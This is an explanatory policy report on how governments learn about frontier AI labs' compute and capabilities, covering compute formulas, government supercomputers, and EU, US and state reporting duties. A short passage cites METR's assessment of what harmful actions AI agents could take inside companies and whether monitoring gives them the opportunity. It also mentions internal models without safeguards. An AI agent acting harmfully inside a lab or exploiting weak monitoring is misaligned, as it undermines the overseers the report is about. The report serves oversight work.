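# Can governments judge the strategic position of AI labs from self-reported compute and capability data?

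## What governments want to know, and what the figures measure

A handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the field call them frontier developers, or labs for short. Governments that oversee AI get much of their information about it from these labs, and they mostly rely on each lab to tell them how much computing power ("compute") it uses and what its unreleased models can do. A self-report is information from a lab that the recipient has not checked.

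To decide whether an AI lab needs closer oversight, an official needs to know how advanced the lab's newest model is, how soon a better one will arrive and how close its rivals are. The lab holds most of that evidence. Facts about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of how fast progress is accelerating, because most of the research happens inside the labs.

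### The parts of strategic position

A lab's strategic position is how far its best models, released or not, are ahead of or behind its rivals', together with its means of keeping or changing that gap. The US government already wants to know something close to this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, is responsible for assessing the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems and the state of international AI competition, according to its parent agency, NIST. Strategic position is easier to handle in four parts, because each bears on a different decision.

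Governments first want to know about the best model a lab has, whether or not anyone outside can use it. From August to October 2026, METR, a US nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and reviews developers' risk claims, studied Anthropic's internal data. It identified three recent unreleased models whose training runs had ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An official who followed only public releases would not have known about them. A government that wants to test a model before the lab puts it to serious use must know that the model exists and roughly when its training will end.

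A lab's lead over its rivals is usually measured in months. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. That comparison covered publicly released models. To measure the lead between the best internal models, an official would need the same information from both labs, so even an honest report from one lab would not be enough. The size of the lead matters most when a government is considering whether to intervene. If it holds back the leading lab for three months and the nearest rival is two months behind, the rival takes the lead. Governments now intervene in this market. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

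Governments also want to know how much compute a lab can draw on to extend its lead or close a gap. Compute figures are most useful for deciding whom to inspect. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, recommends using them to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. Developers can estimate a model's compute before they train it, and cloud companies might be able to confirm the figure without seeing trade secrets. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a rule based on compute falls on the firms best able to bear the burden. The study acknowledges that the link between compute and capability is imperfect and has weakened.

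How much AI speeds up a lab's own research is the hardest part to determine. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it. In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

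A government can use the speed of a lab's research to decide how often to check on it. If the lab doubles its earlier pace, then in the three months after a report it makes as much progress as it used to make in six.

### Chips owned, chips used and operations spent

"Compute" can refer to the chips a company owns, the chips it uses, or the number of operations it used to train one model. Officials who confuse these can badly misjudge which companies are strong.

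Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute the two best-known labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, use. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips these labs use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A register of chip owners would list Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the two labs would hardly appear. It would overstate Google DeepMind's compute, because its parent company rents some chips to Anthropic and uses others for ordinary business such as recommending advertisements. A country's total stock of chips also reveals little about its labs, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably use under half of the world's AI compute.

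To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed. The unit of speed is the FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation). Epoch AI compares the chips' rated speeds on 8-bit numbers, a short format that trades precision for speed. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion such operations a second and Amazon's Trainium2 chip 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, has some 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

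On this scale, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The main input to this outside estimate is a figure for electrical power that OpenAI itself disclosed. Epoch AI puts Anthropic at over a million, and the main input there is an estimate that OpenAI, a competitor, gave its own investors. The totals also depend on what counts as "using" a chip. Cloud companies sell access to the labs' models through their own services, and counting or excluding the chips behind those services can change a lab's total by around 10 to 25%.

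Training compute is the total number of operations that went into one model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple formula for it:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the top speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed the chips achieved on average. Suppose a lab trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. The Commission's own examples give an H100 a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and 40% is a plausible utilisation. Then:

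C = 20,000 × 7,776,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about six times the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Yet 20,000 chips are little more than 1% of OpenAI's fleet, by Epoch AI's estimate, and at the same utilisation the whole fleet could do the same computation in about a day. The other chips serve customers, run experiments or train other models, so a lab can have a very large fleet and still do fairly modest training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to figures from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

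The number format a lab uses can nearly double its compute total. The speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the example applies to 16-bit numbers, while H100-equivalents are calculated from the 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion. The European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the lab in the example had used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, with the same chips, utilisation and 90 days, its total would have been about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. An official comparing two labs' totals therefore needs to know which format each lab used.

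A developer can also estimate training compute from the model instead of the chips. For many large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The European Commission accepts an estimate from either method if the developer judges it accurate to within 30%. If a developer declares 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from about 4.3 × 10^25 to 8.1 × 10^25.

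### Stages of training and use inside the lab

Labs train a model in stages, and compute does different things at different stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text and code. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes this as training a very large predictor and believes later techniques bring out what the predictor can already do. The most important of those techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing a program or solving a scientific problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

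Kaplan puts more weight on this later stage. IT之家 reports that large-scale reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A lab could therefore pretrain one model, declare it, and then train several stronger versions from it.

The stages also overlap. Erben and colleagues point to training data written by other AI models, models that become more capable by reasoning for longer during use, and updates so frequent that it is hard to say when a modified model has become a new one. Such updates make a duty to report "each new model" less clear.

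Labs use many models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes any model doing privileged work, such as AI research or writing training data, even if the public can use it too. The wider definition is more useful for judging strategic position, because a model that helps to build its successor changes the lab's prospects whether or not the public can use it.

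Internal versions may also differ from the public ones. Staff often use "helpful-only" models, which carry out any request, and a lab may let an internal system read its private code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper observe that a public release brings user reports, press coverage and attention from competitors and independent researchers. Internal use produces none of these, so regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do.

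Charnock and colleagues list disclosures that would narrow the gap between what governments want to know and what the figures measure. One is the share of a lab's in-house compute used to run its internal models. Models can often do more with more compute, so this would help outsiders predict what those models can do. A shift of chips and staff towards internal use would also be a sign that the lab is automating its research. Another is how long the models work without human steering, from seconds to days. A third is the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. All three are relevant to how far AI speeds up research, and a figure for training compute includes none of them.

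### Capability scores and risk assessments

A capability score measures how well a model did on a set of tasks under particular conditions, including a limit on how much compute it could use. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, says that most evaluations of AI agents reduce the result to one number that hides this limit. AISI's researchers found that raising the limit changes the measured capability, and even how fast the frontier seems to advance. Two labs could report the same score for models of quite different strength if one lab let its model use more compute.

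A risk assessment argues from evidence, which may include capability scores, that some harm is more or less likely. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and asked about means, motive and opportunity: what harmful things AI agents could do inside a company, why they might try, and whether they would get the chance. Capability scores are mainly evidence about means. A lab that is behind its rivals but monitors its agents carelessly could be running a greater risk than the leader, and inspectors who relied on a capability ranking would then focus on the wrong lab.

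An assessment can also fail to support its conclusion even if every fact in it is right. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR objected to the size of the sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the other evidence was also internal, including Anthropic's own test suites and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. A government that received only the conclusion could not have spotted these weaknesses.

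### False reports and incomplete ones

A report about compute or capability can be false, or true but incomplete. Nuclear inspectors have long called a declaration "correct" if what it states is true and "complete" if it leaves out nothing relevant.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) object that this figure leaves out the cost of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used as a teacher for V3, though they do not dispute the figure itself. They want developers to count everything a project uses, including abandoned branches. The European Commission's guidelines let developers leave out teacher models, failed experiments and exploratory research, but they do count synthetic data that a developer generated and discarded while selecting the best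 samples. A developer can therefore follow the guidelines fully and still report a total well below what the whole project used.

A report can also become incomplete as a lab develops newer models. In its technical document for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR's figure on the company's own capability index was 1.9 because, according to Infobae, METR had included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The lower figure may still have been right for the models it covered.

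Erben and colleagues distinguish verifying a declared amount of training compute from verifying that no training run has gone undeclared. An inspector checking a declared run can start from a figure, a date and a set of chips, but has to search for an undeclared one. For this reason, some proposals add up every declared use of a set of chips and compare the total with the amount of computation the chips could have done. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported compute, and that none has set up an independent technical means of confirming that the figures are accurate or that labs have disclosed all the relevant runs. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with models that labs use internally, in which regulators need information before they can oversee the models, but only oversight could compel the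 labs to provide it.

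## What governments know about the computing power they own

Governments own some powerful computers, mostly in national laboratories and public research centres. They know much more about these machines than about AI labs' chips, but the records are scattered. Each facility describes its machines in its own units and usually leaves out classified systems and rented cloud computing. The US, the UK, the EU and China all publish some information about their computing power, but none appears to publish a full inventory of the AI compute it owns or pays for.

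The closest thing to a shared record is the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. Operators choose whether to submit a machine. The list ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, a precision that suits physical simulations. Labs mostly train AI models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a high rank is weak evidence of strength in AI. The November 2026 edition put China's LineShine first at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second (TOP500, 2026). But LineShine came fourth in June on a mixed-precision test that is closer to AI work, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026).

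The list also misses most of the new AI hardware. Only 27 systems joined it in November, the fewest ever, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to companies putting their chips in AI data centres instead.

### The United States

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has the second, third and fourth machines on the list: El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. Each is at a different national laboratory, which keeps its own record. For El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 AMD chips and 11,520 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) with 96 processor cores each. The total of 1,069,056 cores matches only 11,136 nodes, but this 3% discrepancy hardly matters. Some other machines have no public chip count. The Vanguard USA's *INL Computing Facility Is First DOE-NE HPC User Facility*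 (2026) notes that Idaho National Laboratory launched an AI machine called Arco in November 2026 without stating how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) it contains.

In November 2025 President Trump ordered something closer to a national inventory when he launched the Genesis Mission, a DOE programme to speed up science with AI. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gave the energy secretary 90 days, until 22 February 2026, to identify the federal computing resources available to the mission, including cloud systems and resources available through industry partners. The secretary did not have to publish the result, and no such inventory appears to be public. Even a complete inventory would have left out any federal machine that the mission could not use. The secretary must also report to the President every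 year on the mission's computing platform, but does not have to publish those reports either.

The Department of Energy's slides *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), which officials presented about a month after the 90-day deadline, include a timeline to 2033 of machines at the department's science laboratories. The timeline gives no capacity totals and leaves out El Capitan and the other machines at the nuclear weapons laboratories.

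Less is public about defence and intelligence computing. The Defense Department describes some of its unclassified research machines, but the intelligence agencies publish no totals for the computing they own or rent. Officials with the right clearances may well have better lists.

An inventory compiled from press releases would also include machines that do not exist yet. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* covers plans for two systems at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Equinox with 10,000. Equinox was due for delivery in 2026. Argonne's undated page *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both as "in the planning stages". In July 2026 the NNSA, the department's agency responsible for nuclear weapons, announced plans for two more machines, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos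 (NNSA 2026).

### The UK, the EU and China

The UK's main public programme is the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that the government funds for researchers and smaller companies. In July 2025 the government said it would expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. The largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and its operators advertise a speed of 21 "AI exaflops". That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chips skip part of the arithmetic. H100-equivalents are based on the "dense" speed, without the shortcut, which is half as high. An official who divided 21 exaflops by the dense speed of an H100 would get about 10,600 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the real number. The British state also uses computing power outside the programme, including the computers of the armed forces and intelligence agencies and the cloud services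 that departments rent.

The EU and its member states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Its fastest machine is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, which reached exactly one exaflop on the TOP500 test. EuroHPC also funds "AI factories", which offer computing and support to researchers and companies. One of them, HammerHAI in Stuttgart, is getting a €55 million system with money from EuroHPC, a German federal ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg. If each funder kept its own inventory, the same machine could appear three times. The manufacturer, HPE, advertises more than 15 exaflops of "peak AI inference", meaning speed at running trained models. Makers often quote such figures for 4-bit numbers, so governments cannot simply add them to JUPITER's 64-bit result.

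China's public record is the hardest to use. China stopped submitting its most capable systems to the TOP500 in 2023, according to TechSpot (2026). Then LineShine, at a state supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, entered the list for the first time in June 2026, in first place. China may have other powerful machines that it has kept out of view. The industry ministry publishes a national total for AI computing, which it put at 788 exaflops in mid-2025. If that figure refers to dense 16-bit speed, it is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. But the total includes companies' data centres, so it does not show how much the Chinese state owns.

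### Machines that governments share with companies

Lux, the first big machine DOE has added for the Genesis Mission, shows how much a computer's ownership can differ from its use. OLCF, the computing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, runs Lux for DOE, but the chipmaker AMD shares the cost. An Oak Ridge official told GovCIO Media & Research that this was co-investment and that the laboratory was not buying the system. Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one node running for one hour). Half go to the Genesis Mission, and the rest go to paying customers and AMD's own development and testing.

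A customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to keep about 40 of the roughly 500 nodes running the whole time. If an AI lab bought that much, the same chips could appear in both a government inventory and the lab's own report, and someone comparing the two would count them twice.

The planned centre at Argonne could be even harder to classify. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the laboratory asked companies how they might help build a 100,000-GPU centre and whether they would co-fund it or reserve part of its capacity. Argonne wants to build most of it without taxpayers' money and estimates that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private investment within 18 months (Washington Technology, *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center*, 2026). The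 centre would be the same size as Solstice and may be the same project. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, found it unclear who was paying for Solstice or where it would be built. If investors pay for the centre and reserve much of it, public researchers will have far fewer than 100,000 GPUs.

DOE also uses compute that belongs to others. Oracle agreed to give it access to Nvidia chips while Argonne waits for the new machines. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from its partners, including computing, cloud credits, access to AI models and expertise. By November, Under Secretary Darío Gil valued partners' contributions of computing and technology at $2.5 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). An official cannot convert these sums into a number of chips without knowing how much of each is for computing and at what prices.

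### Government machines beside OpenAI's fleet

Two American machines can be compared fairly directly with a lab's chips. Lux is DOE's newest AI machine, and El Capitan is the fastest US government machine on the TOP500. The conversion divides each machine's 8-bit speed by an H100's 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second. OLCF gives Lux a dense-looking figure of 20 exaflops at 8-bit precision, or 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each GPU, which matches AMD's dense rating:

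(20 × 10^18) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 10,100 H100-equivalents

OLCF states only that Lux has more than 4,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) divided the machine's 64-bit speed by the speed of one GPU and got about 4,030, so the official figures are consistent with each other.

Livermore does not list an 8-bit speed for El Capitan. AMD rates the chip inside it, the MI300A, at about 1.96 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or 99% of an H100:

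44,544 × 0.99 ≈ 44,100 H100-equivalents

The table compares these and some other machines with the 1.743 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI was using in December 2025. JUPITER and Isambard-AI use Nvidia's GH200, which has about the same 8-bit speed as an H100. A Blackwell GPU is about 2.3 times as fast.

| Machine | Who funds it | Chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI |
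|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | US | 44,544 | about 44,000 | 2.5% |
| JUPITER | EU and Germany | about 24,000 | about 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Lux | US and AMD | about 4,030 | about 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Isambard-AI | UK | 5,448 | about 5,400 | 0.3% |
| Solstice (planned) | unclear | 100,000 | about 230,000 | 13% |

LineShine is not in the table because its makers do not seem to have published an 8-bit rating. It has no accelerator chips, and its mixed-precision result was only 3.6 times its 64-bit result, so it is probably much weaker for AI than its first place in the ranking suggests. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that experts interviewed by Reuters also said the ranking does not make it the world's fastest computer for AI.

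El Capitan and Lux together have about 54,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.1% of OpenAI's fleet. Over Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size of that fleet, the share ranges from 2.5% to 4.3%. These figures understate the government's compute because they leave out Frontier and Aurora. But even if each of those had as much compute as El Capitan, the four machines together would equal only about 8% of OpenAI's fleet.

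The dates bias the comparison the other way, because the figure for OpenAI is from the end of 2025 and Lux opened in 2026. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it did so again in 2026, El Capitan and Lux together now amount to less than 1% of it.

Electricity gives a rough check that does not depend on chip ratings. El Capitan drew about 30 megawatts during its TOP500 test, while OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, about 64 times as much. A machine's power draw is slightly different from the capacity of many data centres, but by this measure too, El Capitan is at most a few percent of the size of OpenAI's fleet.

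A careless conversion could hide most of this gap. Solstice and Equinox have an advertised combined speed of 2,200 "AI exaflops", and ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* found it unclear whether the figure was measured or theoretical. Dividing that figure by an H100's dense 8-bit speed gives 1.1 million H100-equivalents, close to two thirds of OpenAI's fleet. But the advertised speed matches Nvidia's rating for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, which is about four times the dense 8-bit speed, so the machines' 110,000 chips are equivalent to only about 250,000 H100s.

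### What a government could train or test itself

On paper, the US government could train a large model on its own machines. If DOE used all of Lux for 90 days, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, it could do:

(20 × 10^18) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about six times the EU's threshold and in the range of many of Anthropic's 2026 models. With only the half of Lux that belongs to the Genesis Mission, the same run would take 180 days. El Capitan could do it in about three weeks at the same utilisation, but the government needs that machine to maintain its nuclear weapons.

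A single training run is only a small part of what it takes to compete with a lab, though. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development. Half of its year-end fleet would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 86 times Lux. DOE has also promised its computing to others. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), 278 research teams are to get access to the mission's platform, including its high-performance computing. A government that wanted to train a frontier model would have to displace much of that work and would still need the data, software and experienced staff that the labs have.

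Testing takes much less hardware. Each GPU in Lux has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a node with eight of them has about 2,300. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and would fit in less than half of one node's memory. Thorough tests of AI agents can use a great deal of compute, but many tests would not be limited by hardware.

Even with enough computing power, a government can't run a lab's unreleased model on its own machine without the weights, the file of trained parameters that is among the lab's most valuable secrets. Lux's security level allows export-controlled data, and its operators are still planning stricter controls, but a lab might reasonably want more protection than that before handing over its best model. The Genesis platform has a gateway where scientists pick a company's frontier model and get a key to use it, but the company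 still controls the model. CAISI likewise depends on the labs' cooperation to test models before release.

Better records of public machines would help governments plan research and decide where to run tests, but they would reveal almost nothing about the labs, which mostly use chips owned by companies. Five large US cloud and internet companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Counting every chip DOE owns would not narrow the 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet, which spans about 930,000 H100-equivalents, 17 times the combined size of El Capitan and Lux.

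## What AI developers must or choose to tell governments

Governments learn about AI labs through a mixture of laws, agreements and promises. The European Commission can demand a model's training compute and fine the developer for a wrong answer. As of December 2026, the US has no federal equivalent. Federal officials depend on what the labs agree to show them, while California collects some reports on risk. From October 2023 to January 2025, a federal order required reporting that covered more of what an official would want to know about compute than anything the US has put in its place.

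### The reporting order that the US revoked

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order set one reporting threshold for models and another for the computers that train them.

The threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would need about 146 days to reach the higher threshold. A company that was developing such a model, or intended to, had to tell the Commerce Department about its current and planned training, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. The department could therefore have learned about a model before it was trained. The company also had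 to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful.

The second threshold applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster of connected machines in one data centre. They had to report its location and total computing power if its theoretical top speed was at least 10^20 operations per second. At the H100's 8-bit speed, that is:

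10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s

At 16-bit speed, the threshold is about 101,000 chips, and the order did not specify a number format. Even on the lower count, a lab with ten separate sites of 40,000 chips each would have had nothing to report. Labs also rent most of their chips, so cloud companies would have filed many of the reports, and the department would have had to work out who was using the machines.

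In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to disclose any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the speed threshold, that they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

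Very little is public about what companies filed. The bureau ran a pilot survey of developers in early 2024, and the White House announced that January that it had compelled the makers of the most powerful systems to report, especially on safety tests. The government kept the answers confidential. The Defense Production Act allows officials to inspect records and premises, but the proposed rule relied on written answers. Wilful refusal carried a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important can bring a longer sentence, five years, under a general law that is still in force.

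The Commerce Department never finalised the rule, and the quarterly reports never began. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (law firm Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, 2026).

### The EU's power to ask and to test

The EU's AI Act applies to companies, including American ones, that place general-purpose models on the EU market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Labs allocate chips to large training runs well in advance, so a developer may have to notify the Commission before a run ends. A developer may argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but it must still notify the Commission.

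Developers must also keep technical documents that include the compute and time they used for training. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for these documents. The EU can therefore get a compute figure for each model, within the 30% tolerance that the Commission's guidelines allow.

The AI Office can test a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a serious risk. It can require access to the model through the developer's software interface or to the source code, and can appoint outside experts. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine for incomplete information covers only answers to the AI Office's questions,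 so the office still has to know what to ask. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

Most of the large labs follow a Code of Practice that the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds both. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. It updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

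The Model Report covers the risks the developer looked for, how it tested for them and why it decided to go ahead. It must also describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Of everything labs must report, this comes closest to showing how much AI is speeding up their own research, but a developer can meet the requirement without estimating the speed-up.

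The Act is weakest on models that never leave the lab. Its preamble makes an exception for a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab that used its best model only for research could at least argue that it did not have to tell the Commission anything about the model until it decided to sell it.

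### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

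The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The developer also writes the assessment and decides how to summarise it. The office receives a conclusion about risk, but may not learn which models the developer uses, how capable they are or how many chips they run on.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a lab or test a model, so the office would probably need a whistleblower to find out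 that a summary was wrong. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. Its main improvement for officials is faster reporting, because developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of the 15 days California allows. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising large companies. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

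Neither state requires a lab to report its training compute. Each developer works out for itself whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations, and it has nothing to send if it concludes that the model fell below that threshold, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did.

### Voluntary access in Washington

The main federal channel is a set of agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

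The agreements give CAISI access to models before release, and officials do the testing themselves, which makes the results much better evidence than a lab's own scores. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

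But the labs take part by choice. NIST's announcement does not mention compute, a timetable, a penalty or any event that would oblige a lab to offer a model. The general law against false statements to federal agencies covers voluntary statements too, so a lab would take a real legal risk if it lied to CAISI about a model, but normally not if it left a stronger model unmentioned.

President Trump added a second channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give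 the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

This arrangement has three drawbacks for judging strategic position. It concerns cyber capabilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not qualify. The access period counts back from a planned release to partners, so it never begins for a model the lab keeps to itself. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a lab that gave the government two days would still comply with the order.

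The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Agencies finished the detailed framework in August, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published it, so outsiders cannot tell what the labs agreed to provide. It is also unclear how free the labs are to decline, given the administration's control over who can use some new models.

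The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is easy to mistake for a reporting agreement. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general.) The signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each promised four things:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use
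- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator to assess them independently
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors

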